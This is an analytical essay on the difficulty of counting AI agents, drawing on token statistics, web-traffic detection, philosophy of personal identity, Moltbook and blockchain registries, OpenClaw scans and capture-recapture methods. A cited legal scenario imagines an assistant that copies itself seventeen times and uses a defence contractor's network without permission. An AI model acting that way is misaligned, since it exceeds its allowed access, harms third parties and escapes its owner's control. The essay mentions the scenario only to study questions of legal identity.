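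EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of the 790 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The agentic share of keys could be much smaller. A software company might put a thousand customers' agents on one key, while a hobbyist might make a new key for every experiment.

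The agentic share of tokens also depends on counting the same text many times. In September, just under 90% of agentic tokens were text the model had already processed. About 1% were output, compared with about 12% for human keys. Agentic keys used about seven times as many tokens as human keys in the last week of that month, so at those rates the models wrote a little over half as much for agents as for people (7 × 1% against 12%).

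OpenRouter estimated that it handled about 1% of the world's AI use when its volume was roughly 28 trillion tokens a week. October's total works out at about 178 trillion a week, so its share may have grown since. SaaStr, a site for software companies, considers the data a fair guide to global trends because half of the volume comes from outside the United States. But OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and favour openly available models, so their habits may not indicate how a bank that buys directly from one vendor uses AI.

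A single application can also greatly affect the figures. In one week, an agent called Hermes used 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the other 49 applications on OpenRouter's list combined. Hermes is free software that people run for themselves, so this one name covers an unknown number of agents. Some users complain that it needs more tokens than its rival OpenClaw, according to The Batch's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations*. People who switched from OpenClaw to Hermes could raise OpenRouter's agent traffic without running any more agents. The list also leaves out applications that don't send an optional label with their requests, because OpenRouter uses that label to credit tokens to an application (Willison, 2025, *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*).

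Published accounts put Hermes at about 20% of all agent traffic, apparently by dividing its 1.5 trillion tokens by the 7.3 trillion that agents used in mid-August. The 7.3 trillion is probably a daily average, although some reports call it weekly. Six months earlier, agents and people had each used 0.5 trillion tokens, and agents' use had since grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold. The earlier combined total of about 1 trillion matches OpenRouter's daily average for January, when it handled about 32 trillion tokens over the month. If the Hermes figure covers a week, its share of agent traffic was nearer 3%.

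If each session used a million tokens, as in Artificial Analysis's recorded coding work, October's agentic tokens would cover about 19 million sessions a day. That figure wouldn't show whether a thousand agents or ten million ran the sessions.

### Agents on the web

Website operators see even less of an agent than a model's vendor does. Their sites receive requests from an address, along with whatever name the software gives.

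The most widely quoted figures are for bots, which include any program that visits websites. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 and says they overtook people that month. The French technology group Thales put bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 but says they overtook people in 2023. Fortune (2026) says the figures disagree because there is no standard measure and no company sees the whole web.

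Most of these bots aren't agents. Many are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of crawler requests in June were for AI training. Another 36% or so came from crawlers that mix search, training and work for agents, and Cloudflare doesn't give a separate figure for the agent work.

HUMAN Security, a firm that protects websites from bots, measures agents separately. In its 2025 data, which cover more than a quadrillion interactions, agent traffic grew by 7,851%, or about 80-fold (MediaPost, *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*), but remained a tiny percentage of the total (*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, 2026). In June 2026, 47.6% of agent traffic came from one product, the Comet browser, which can click and type for its user. Claude had 20.8% and OpenAI's Atlas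 browser 16.5% (HUMAN Security, 2026). Total agent traffic rose by 14.8% that month and then fell in July (HUMAN Security, *State of Agentic Traffic*, 2026). A change in how often Comet loads pages could move the total that much even if the number of people using it stayed the same.

Detecting agents by name is unreliable. The security firm DataDome found that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, and it recorded 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler.

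Akamai, another company that delivers web traffic, has tried to recognise agents by how they move the mouse. It says it treats each mouse event like a word in a sentence and trains a model on the sequences. People wander, backtrack and pause, whereas an agent tends to go straight to a button, click it and then do nothing for two or three seconds while the language model generates the next step. Akamai reports that the people its detection model misclassifies as agents are mostly those who open a page, click one link and leave.

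Such mistakes matter a great deal when agents are rare. Suppose a website has a million visits, 1,000 of them by agents, and a detector flags 90% of the agent visits and 1% of the human ones. It would flag 900 agent visits and 9,990 human visits, so the website would report nearly 11 times as many agent visits as it had.

Even a perfect detector would count requests rather than agents. A researcher at IBM points out that a research agent may run about 20 searches for one question, so 1,000 agent requests could come from 50 agents answering one question each or from a single agent that checks prices all day. The agents' share of requests can also rise because people make fewer of them. If a website gets 900 requests from people and 100 from agents, the agents' share is 10%. If the people's requests then fall to 400 because more of them read a summary elsewhere, the share doubles to 20% even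 though the agents haven't changed. The bug-fixing firm's 242 instances work on the firm's own code all day, so they might not add any requests to these figures.

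## The view that there is no single number of agents

The bug-fixing firm has 1, 3, 40 or 242 agents, depending on which of its records you consult. People who think there is no single number of agents attribute this to the question "how many agents?" rather than to the records. They think the question is incomplete because it doesn't specify what kind of thing to count and when to count two of them as one.

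The logician Gottlob Frege argued in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that a number depends on the unit being counted. Anyone can weigh a pile of playing cards, but nobody can give its number without knowing whether to count cards or packs. The *Iliad* can be counted as one poem, 24 books or many thousands of verses. Frege also noticed that some words don't pick out anything countable. Every part of a red scarf is itself red, so a drawer with a red scarf in it has no definite number of red things. "Agent" has a milder form of this problem, since a lead agent and its five sub-agents can together make up one larger agent.

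*One Plus One Equals Two Ones* (2025) describes everyday counting as two steps. A person first gathers distinct individuals, then ignores their differences and counts them as examples of one type. The first step requires a decision about what belongs in the collection, and the second requires a decision about which differences to ignore.

Applied to AI agents, the argument has four steps:

1. A count needs a kind of thing and a rule for when two things of that kind are the same one.
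2. The word "agent" covers several kinds, from stored definitions to running instances, and each kind can have more than one rule, such as counting definitions by ID or by version.
3. These kinds and rules give different numbers for the same facts, and neither the facts nor the meaning of "agent" favours one of them.
4. So "how many agents are there?" has no answer until someone chooses a kind and a rule.

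A critic would probably object to the third step, because context often settles what kind of thing is being counted without anyone noticing. A librarian who asks how many books are on a shelf means copies, but one who asks how many books Agatha Christie wrote means titles. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on language models for assuming an answer to what counts as one. It proposes four levels of analysis, inspired by an analogy with software. Ordinary software can already be counted in several ways, since a word processor can be one program, a dozen versions or millions of installed copies. Each context may therefore have a correct number of agents, but a headline about "the number of AI agents in the world" usually gives no context.

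### One fork, counted five ways

Even after we choose a kind to count, the rule for sameness can fail to give a clear answer. Suppose one of the firm's instances starts work on a bug at 10:00. At 10:10 an engineer forks the instance, and two instances continue from the same ten minutes of work. At 10:11 the engineer discards one of them, and the other finishes the repair at 10:20.

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in which a person divides in two, for example when surgeons transplant each half of the brain into a different body. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) starts from the fact that one thing can't be identical to two different things. The original instance can't be both of the later ones, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other. Parfit prefers to say that the original is neither. On that description, one agent ended at 10:10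 and two new ones began, so three agents worked on the bug.

Oddly, this means that because a copy ran for one minute, the agent that finished the repair is not the agent that started it, even if the survivor took exactly the steps it would have taken alone. Without the fork, a single agent would have done the whole repair. Parfit responded that identity matters less than people think. He thought that what matters in survival is relation R, the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and relation R connects the original to both successors.

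David Lewis tried to keep both ideas in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He thinks of a person as a series of stages spread out over time, much as a road is spread out over space. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain that a person, on his view, is the longest possible series in which relation R connects every stage to every other. The fork contains two such series. Both begin with the shared ten minutes, after which one contains the discarded minute and the other contains the rest of the repair. Lewis would therefore say there were two agents from the start, which shared all their stages until 10:10.

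It seems wrong to count two agents at 10:05 rather than one. Lewis replies that people don't always count by identity. If two roads merge for a mile, someone who walks across the merged stretch has crossed one road for most practical purposes. Similarly, one can count agents as one at 10:05 if they share the same stage at that time. This relation is weaker than identity because two different agents can share a stage. Counting this way gives one agent at 10:05 and two just after 10:10.

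A count by strict identity would also depend on later events. If a session sat in storage from March until an engineer forked it in June, there would have been two agents in March, so the firm would have to correct its March figure.

Parfit replied to Lewis in 1976 that if relation R contains everything that matters, and isn't identity, then identity isn't what matters. In the fork, relation R connects the discarded agent's stage at 10:05 to a stage at 10:15, but the later stage belongs to the other agent. Parfit's reply matters little for the count, but more for deciding whether the discarded agent lost anything.

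Peter Geach rejected the idea of identity that Parfit and Lewis share. He held that "the same" is incomplete without a noun, and that two things can be the same in one respect and different in another. The two instances at 10:10 come from the same agent definition but are different sessions. Critics object that if two things really are the same, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Yet after 10:11 only one of the instances is still running. Geach has to accept that two instances can be the same definition even though something is true of one and not the other.

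| Treatment | 10:05 | Between 10:10 and 10:11 | 10:15 | Different agents in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit: the original is neither successor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lewis, counting by identity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lewis, counting by shared stage | 1 | 2 | 1 | none, as the relation applies only to one moment |
| Geach, same agent definition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geach, same session | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

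Three of the five rows give the same count at every moment, but the totals for the whole repair range from one to three, so a stock of agents is more reliable here than a flow. The totals differ more if a firm forks often. If the firm's software split each of its 40 main instances into ten, the day's total of main agents would be 400 by Lewis's identity rule and 440 by Parfit's.

Anthropic's Agent SDK settles the matter by convention. It gives a new session ID only to the copy, which produces the numbers in the last row. But the ID doesn't reflect anything important about the work, because the engineer could just as easily discard the original and let the copy finish.

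Ordinary speakers may not follow one rule for counting either. *Worms, Stages, and Sometimes Neither* (2025) argues that people's judgments about persons concern momentary stages in some contexts, and longer segments or whole lives in others. Someone asking how many agents are running probably wants to count stages, while someone asking how many the firm used last year wants to count whole histories.

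### What a user is talking to

Even without forks, philosophers disagree about how many entities take part in a chat. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rules out the model itself because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. He rules out the hardware because a conversation often moves between machines, since a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas.

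A third candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers a fourth, the thread, because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a review of the paper, describes a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before. When a conversation forks, two instances receive the same history, so under this definition there are two threads with a shared beginning, much like Lewis's two persons.

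Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to threads without claiming that every thread has a mind. A system has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat would qualify, so having quasi-beliefs is a weak test of what belongs in a count of agents.

The same review objects that someone could alternate between two models on every token and still get coherent text. It suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of the single token. A coding agent's typical 150-token reply would then involve 150 threads, which would be useless as a count of agents.

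Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a clinic where patients see a new doctor at every visit. Reading the notes, however detailed, doesn't turn the new doctor into the old one. The article answers with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but still holds the same items when shoppers come back. The example shows that one thing can persist across many machines, which is enough for counting threads, but nobody thinks a shopping cart has a point of view. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against Birch's view that the characters in these conversations are only projections by the user.

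Beckmann and Butlin think Birch underestimates how much passes from one step to the next. They point to the model's cache, which links each new token to all the earlier ones. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it uses 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. Each link carries 128 numbers, so about 8 million numbers connect the new token to a transcript of only 100 tokens.

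A defender of Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights determine all of those numbers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes chat services that free the memory after each reply and recalculate the whole history when the next message arrives, possibly on a different server. The links survive only because the same model rebuilds them from the same text. A different model would build different links. This helps explain why Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread when a service switches models.

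They also take seriously two newer candidates based on personas, the characters a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. A long conversation can push a model from the assistant into a persona with opposite values. On the first view, this change replaces one individual with another. One objection is that the new individual would begin with full access to the old one's memories, and people usually say that a man whose personality changes after a brain injury is still the same man. On the second view, one persona of one model is a single mind, present in every conversation where that persona appears. That mind could believe contradictory things in two chats at once and remember neither chat in a third.

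Suppose a chat service uses two models to handle 1,000 conversations in one evening. In 100 of them, the service switches once from one model to the other. In 50 others, spread across both models, the model switches from the assistant persona to a second persona, which is the same in all 50.

| What counts as one | Number that evening |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 |
| Persona of a model, across all conversations | 4 |
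| Thread | 1,000 |
| Virtual instance | 1,100 |
| Persona within a virtual instance | 1,150 |

If the company later trained its models so that the second persona never appeared, the 4 would fall to 2 and the 1,150 to 1,100, even with just as many conversations. The number of personas also depends on whether they have natural boundaries inside the model, which researchers haven't established. Better evidence could rule out some of these rows. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that there may turn out to be no single clearly correct answer.

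Asking models how many agents there are wouldn't settle the question, because their answers would partly reflect how their developers had trained them. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to hold five different self-conceptions. One identified "I" with the weights, another with the instance and another with the whole model family, and each had its own criteria for sameness, persistence and ending. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers another candidate, a self that comes into being with each message from the user and lies dormant in between. A count taken between messages would miss that self.

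### One rack, a hundred conversations

Counting hardware does not easily settle these disputes. It is clear where one rack of chips ends and the next begins, but batching lets a single rack serve hundreds of users cheaply at the same time.

At each step the rack takes one list of numbers for every conversation in the batch and stacks the lists as the rows of a table, X. It then multiplies the whole table by a table of weights, W:

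Y = XW

Each row of Y depends only on the matching row of X, so conversation 37 gets the same result, apart from rounding, as it would if it ran alone. For each conversation, attention to earlier text uses only that conversation's own cache. After the batch passes through all the layers, every conversation in it is one token longer.

The chips in a rack process many conversations together, with the calculations for each kept separate, and no chip is dedicated to one conversation. A rack of 72 GPUs that serves 100 conversations could count as 72 things, one thing or 100 things, and the next message in any of those conversations may go to another rack. Rethink Priorities compares a server to an agency of identical scriptwriters, any of whom may write the next line of a script while also working on many others.

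Derek Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what follows if running one such conversation alone would produce a conscious mind. A cluster of GPUs could then contain many interwoven minds, or at most one. He finds both options coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

Suppose two conversations are running on separate racks, and the operator moves both to one rack to save electricity when demand is low. Strangely, under the second option the number of minds could then fall from two to one, although neither user would notice any change. Under the first option the number would stay at two, but then the count would depend on the conversations rather than the hardware.

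Birch's own candidates for consciousness also have no single count. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks only a physical implementation of a model or a single forward pass (one run of the calculation through all the layers) could plausibly be conscious. But a batch of 100 conversations goes through the layers together, which could be counted as one pass or 100.

### Clouds, companies and software processes

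One reply is that people often count things with unclear boundaries. Clouds can drift into each other, and a photographer can still say that there are about a dozen over the harbour. A parent company with 40 subsidiaries is one business group or 41 legal entities, and statisticians can publish both figures. Software engineers have also worked with forks for decades. When a Unix process forks, the parent keeps its process number and the child gets a new one, so an administrator can list the running processes without a theory of identity.

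The reply is a good answer to the problem of vagueness, since deciding whether two wisps are one cloud might change the photographer's count only from twelve to eleven or thirteen. With agents, the choice of kind changes the firm's answer from 1 to 242, and defining the boundaries of each kind more carefully won't remove that difference. Weather observers also avoid the problem by recording how many eighths of the sky the clouds cover, which suits their purpose better than a count.

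Companies and processes in the examples can be counted because somebody stipulated a unit, which the fourth step of the argument allows. Once the firm says that it is counting running instances and that a fork makes a new one, it has a definite number. An engineer planning hardware can count concurrent instances and an auditor can count definitions, without either having to refute the other.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, takes this approach despite his doubts about shared hardware. He wants to forecast how many AI systems will have traits that make them look like candidates for moral concern, such as stable goals and a coherent personality. Because systems can be cloned or forked, he counts the interfaces that users see, so one model on one cluster that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds. He forecasts that there could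 be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% range spanning several orders of magnitude.

People who hold that there is no single number of agents can accept all of this and still object to totals that mix units. If three firms report 1 definition, 40 sessions and 242 instances, the sum of 283 is not a count of any one kind of thing. IDC's world total may mix units in this way, and if it does, a larger sample would not fix the problem.

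### Counting only agents that last

Marek Rosa, the founder of the AI company GoodAI, wants to count only agents that persist. In an early 2026 post on X, he called for a new global metric for autonomous agents, comparable to GDP or population size. Keep My Claw's *The Agent Census Problem* quotes his conditions, which include an identity, memory, learning, a personality that develops and "running 24/7 nonstop". He excludes standalone language models, scripted bots and coding agents like Claude Code.

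By this standard the bug-fixing firm has no agents, because its instances start fresh with each report and end within minutes. An assistant that has run on someone's computer for six months and keeps files of notes on its owner's projects might count as one. The standard fits a common feeling that something should last for a while before it is counted in a population. It would also exclude most of the sub-agents and forks that make the other counts fluctuate.

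Keep My Claw goes further and identifies the agent with its memory files. It argues that the model's weights are the same for everyone, so the accumulated notes distinguish one agent from another. Keep My Claw, which sells backups of those files, concludes that the important number is how many agents would survive a hardware failure.

Files are easy to copy, though. If the owner restores a backup on a second laptop while the first is still running, two assistants have the same six months of memory, and the fork problem returns. A hundred instances could also read and write one shared set of notes. Persistence helps decide which things are worth counting, but it doesn't determine when two of them are the same.

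The vendor Keep My Claw considers an agent without its memory a different entity, yet it recommends keeping old versions of the memory so that an owner can undo damage "without losing identity". Restoring the previous day's version presumably leaves the same agent, but restoring the first day's version removes almost everything that made the agent distinctive, and the post doesn't specify where between the two a new agent begins.

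### Where choosing a unit is not enough

Stipulating what counts as one agent can't settle whether discarding the instance at 10:11 harmed anyone. That question arises only if some AI systems have moral standing. If they do, the number of beings a deletion affects depends on what those systems are like, and a statistician can't reduce it by counting in larger units.

*One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts two views from the literature on AI welfare. On the first, every conversation thread has its own welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly. On the second, the welfare subject is the base model. A firm that deletes 1,260 stored sessions might end 1,260 subjects on the first view and none on the second, since the model still exists.

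The three treatments of the fork also matter more here than they did for an inventory. Lewis's description implies that one agent stopped existing after eleven minutes. Parfit would put less weight on that, because everything the discarded instance had done or learned, except in its last minute, continued in the other one. Geach would ask "the same what?", and the answer would have to be a kind of thing that can be harmed, which an agent definition probably isn't.

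A weighted total allows for differences between systems, but someone still has to decide how many systems there are. Shiller gives a system between 1 and 3 points for each of five traits, then squares the sum and divides by 225, the highest possible result. A system with 10 points gets 100/225, or about 0.44, and one with 7 points gets 49/225, or about 0.22. A hundred virtual friends with 10 points each would add up to about 44 full minds, but if they were one system with a hundred screens, the total would be about 0.44.

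A similar difficulty arises in using law to influence agents directly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. Together with agents from other companies, the copies end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one actor or 18, and some of the other companies' agents no longer exist when investigators arrive.

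A stipulated unit may be enough for what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which means tracing each action to a responsible human. If a lawmaker required every instance to carry its owner's name, it wouldn't matter much whether the 18 were one agent or many. Thick identity is more demanding because it requires separating agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved and gives it a reason to behave differently. Fining an instance that ended months ago wouldn't deter anything, even if a court declared each instance a separate offender.

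Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, and would lose some of them if it broke the law. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because they could lose those resources by choosing carelessly. Over time, each A-corp would come to match a real agent. This depends on AIs recognizing which other AIs share their goals. If they often got that wrong, there would still be a definite number of A-corps, but the law might punish the wrong agents.

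## Whether an outsider can check a count

A company that has chosen a unit can count its agents from its own records. Outsiders usually can't see those records, so they have to trust the company or look for other evidence.

People who accept operators' counts can point out that nobody else has complete records. Microsoft can count the entries in its registry, and a listed company that gave investors a false total could face lawsuits. Critics reply that even an accurate total can mean very little. If creating an agent is free, people will do it for fun, for publicity or by accident, and the operator has little reason to remove the extra agents. Counting daily active agents doesn't fully solve this, because a script could make a thousand idle agents do one trivial task every morning.

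### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers as a personal assistant.

Within days, Moltbook was reporting 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a key in the website's code gave anyone access to its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which supports Moltbook's total, but records of only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

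A program could register an agent on Moltbook by sending the site a request, and the site didn't limit the number of requests, so a simple loop could register millions of agents. The site also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and people could post as "agents" by sending the same kind of request. Moltbook had a rule of one agent per human, but researchers who tested it found it trivial to bypass, according to The Decoder.

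*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had his own agent register 1 million accounts on Moltbook. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* puts the number at hundreds of thousands. Moltbook showed just over 1.6 million agents on 5 February. If Nagli's million accounts were still included, one person's test made up about 60% of that count.

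The number of owners is also uncertain. Linking an agent to a human is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so the 17,000 probably leaves out anyone who registered agents without claiming them. The ratio of 88 to 1 shows that most accounts had no separate person behind them, but not how many agents a typical owner had.

Far fewer accounts posted or commented than registered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected posts and comments from 27 January to 6 October and found that 184,909 accounts had written at least one. They put this at about 12% of registered agents, based on a total of 1.5 million, but it is less than 7% of the more than 2.8 million that the homepage later displayed. Weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, while the displayed total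 kept rising.

Researchers who collect the same public posts can get different counts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found 38,830 accounts that had posted and 18,285 that had commented by 8 February. Even if no account did both, the total is about 57,000, less than half the weekly peak that De Marzo and colleagues found. The peak may have come after 8 February, or one of the collections may have missed many accounts.

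Schlicht did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, but others offered a partial defence. Wiz wrote that the lack of safeguards was probably less a flaw than a sign of how new such sites were, with builders still working out what identity and participation should mean for agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* argued that the volume of posts, among other signs, made it believable that bots wrote much of the content. That reasonably answers the charge that people faked the posts, but it doesn't support the figure of 1.5 million. The 184,909 accounts wrote 23.8 million posts and comments in eight months, or about 129 each, so a much smaller population could produce a large volume of posts.

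### A registry that anyone can read

Outsiders could check Moltbook's database only because of a security mistake. They can check a blockchain registry without one, because a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum network on 29 January 2026, lets anyone give an agent a public ID by paying a transaction fee.

The fees are probably small. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that posting a review of an agent had a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the BNB Smart Chain and Base networks. Registering an agent is a different transaction, but it is unlikely to cost far more.

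Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on the three networks up to 13 May. Each registration should link to a file that describes the agent and lists the services others can use to reach it.

| Network | Registered agents | Entries with no link to a file | Entries with a valid file and a declared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
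| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

The last column comes to about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Even that probably overstates the number of active agents, since an agent can declare a service without ever doing any work.

On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half of the network's total. But bulk registration isn't always an attempt to inflate the count. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 IDs on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, much as a company might set up accounts for its customers.

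Counting only agents with reviews wouldn't remove the padding either. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base as apparently coordinated accounts, which one person can run while posing as many people. Without those accounts' reviews, 78% of the reviewed agents on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid reviews left.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry had grown to 386,665 agents on 26 networks by 3 August. Its totals for Ethereum (29,172) and Base (40,591) are lower than the totals from May, which is odd because the ledger keeps a permanent record of every registration. The totals probably differ because Xiong and colleagues read the registrations from the ledger itself, while Jin and colleagues took each network's total from a public interface, which may leave some entries out. Anyone could check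 which totals are right by reading the ledger again, but nobody outside Microsoft can do that with Microsoft's registry.

### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

Security companies can count some agents without the operator's help by scanning the internet. A scanner sends a request to every public address and compares the replies with a signature, a pattern that identifies the software. It usually tries particular ports, the numbered channels on which programs listen for connections. OpenClaw listens on port 18789 by default.

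The companies call what they find "instances", but each is an installed copy of OpenClaw, whether or not it is doing any work. Several teams counted these installations in early 2026:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after two earlier names for the software.
- *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) matched page titles and other technical traces, and counted installations with one particular security flaw.
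- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes a probe that the security firm Bitsight built to recognise all three names. Bitsight used it to sweep port 18789 across the whole internet every day.
- SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports the first day of a scan whose public dashboard updates every 15 minutes.
- CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched Censys's data for services on four ports that Censys had labelled as OpenClaw.

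Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks found a much higher figure when he checked Censys during an interview in late March.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | over 17,500, all with one flaw |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 in all |
| SecurityScorecard | first 24 hours of its scan | over 40,000 |
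| SecurityScorecard, according to CyberDesserts | February peak | 135,000 |
| Maor, according to Claw Times | late March | almost 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 |

Some of the differences reflect real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The counts also depend on which signatures a search looks for. The software took the name OpenClaw on 30 January, so a search for the two older titles a day later probably missed the newest installations.

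The length of the scan also affects the total. Bitsight's general scanner checks hundreds of ports, so it takes a long time to cover the internet, and on 27 January it found only about 350 installations. Cruz explains that these were just the ones it happened to reach that day. The figure of over 30,000 counts the distinct installations found over 13 days of sweeps, including any that their owners soon deleted, so it is larger than the number online on a typical day.

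The two late-March figures are harder to reconcile, since both come from Censys's data and one is about eight times the other. Maor may have used a broader search that matched other software or several services on one machine. CyberDesserts published the exact query behind its figure, so anyone with access to Censys can repeat or criticise it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, nevertheless repeats the larger figure. A later bulletin, ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000.

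Even the direction of the trend depends on the figures compared. CyberDesserts reports a fall of about 53% between February and 31 March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's peak with a search of Censys's data. Comparing that search with Censys's January figure would suggest that the number almost tripled over two months, although the two figures come from different queries. Maor's checks suggest that the number doubled in one week.

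All of these scans miss installations behind a firewall that blocks outside connections. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, which a scan can't detect either. The scans therefore mostly count installations whose owners ignored this advice. If an owner closes the port, the installation drops out of the count even though the agent keeps running, so the count can fall because security improved rather than because there are fewer agents.

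### What the Torpig botnet showed about counting addresses

Security researchers had similar trouble counting botnets, groups of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. In early 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days. They registered web addresses that the infected computers were due to contact for instructions, so the computers reported to the researchers' server instead.

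The server received connections from 1,247,642 different internet addresses. But the malicious software on each infected computer also sent an identifier derived from the computer's hard disk. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues used these identifiers and a few other details to estimate in *Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (2009) that about 182,800 machines were infected. Counting addresses would have made the botnet look nearly seven times as large.

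Addresses change because internet providers lend them to customers temporarily. When a home router reconnects, it may get a new address, and the old one may go to a neighbour. One infected computer used 694 addresses in the ten days. The error was much smaller over short periods, and the number of addresses in a single hour gave a good estimate of how many machines were online. A long OpenClaw scan that identified installations by address could therefore overcount them.

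Counting addresses can also give too low a total, because several computers in an office or home often share one. About 79% of the Torpig machines were behind a firewall or a similar shared connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard's early total of 40,214 OpenClaw installations came from 28,663 addresses.

The Torpig researchers could see machines behind firewalls because those machines contacted the server themselves. Agents similarly contact the company that supplies their model, so that company is in a far better position to count them than someone scanning from outside. But an agent's requests don't carry anything like the hard-disk identifier. A new instance has no hardware of its own, and a program can easily give it a new ID.

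### Capture-recapture

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without seeing them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. The formula is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the total population, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples, and m is the number that appear in both.

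Suppose a researcher sees 200 agents on a website on Monday and 150 on Tuesday, and 30 of Tuesday's agents, or 20%, were also there on Monday. If Monday's 200 agents also make up 20% of all the agents, the total is about 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. The researcher has seen 320 different agents and can estimate that another 680 exist.

The estimate assumes that the population doesn't change between the samples, that every agent is equally likely to appear, and that the researcher can recognise an agent seen before. Short-lived agents break the first assumption. Suppose there are always 1,000 agents, but new ones replace half of them before Tuesday. Only about 100 of the 200 agents sampled on Monday remain, so a sample of 150 should include about 15 of them. The estimate becomes 200 × 150 ÷ 15 = 2,000, although only 1,000 agents exist at any one time and 1,500 existed over the two days. If every agent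 runs for 12 minutes, none of Monday's appear on Tuesday, and the formula divides by zero.

Forks cause a different error. Suppose all 1,000 agents fork once on Monday night and the researcher recognises agents by what they remember. There are now 2,000 agents, and 400 of them remember being in Monday's sample. A sample of 150 should include 30 of these, so the estimate is still 1,000 even though the population has doubled. Giving every copy a new ID would correct the estimate in this example, but anyone who reissued IDs could then make old agents look new.

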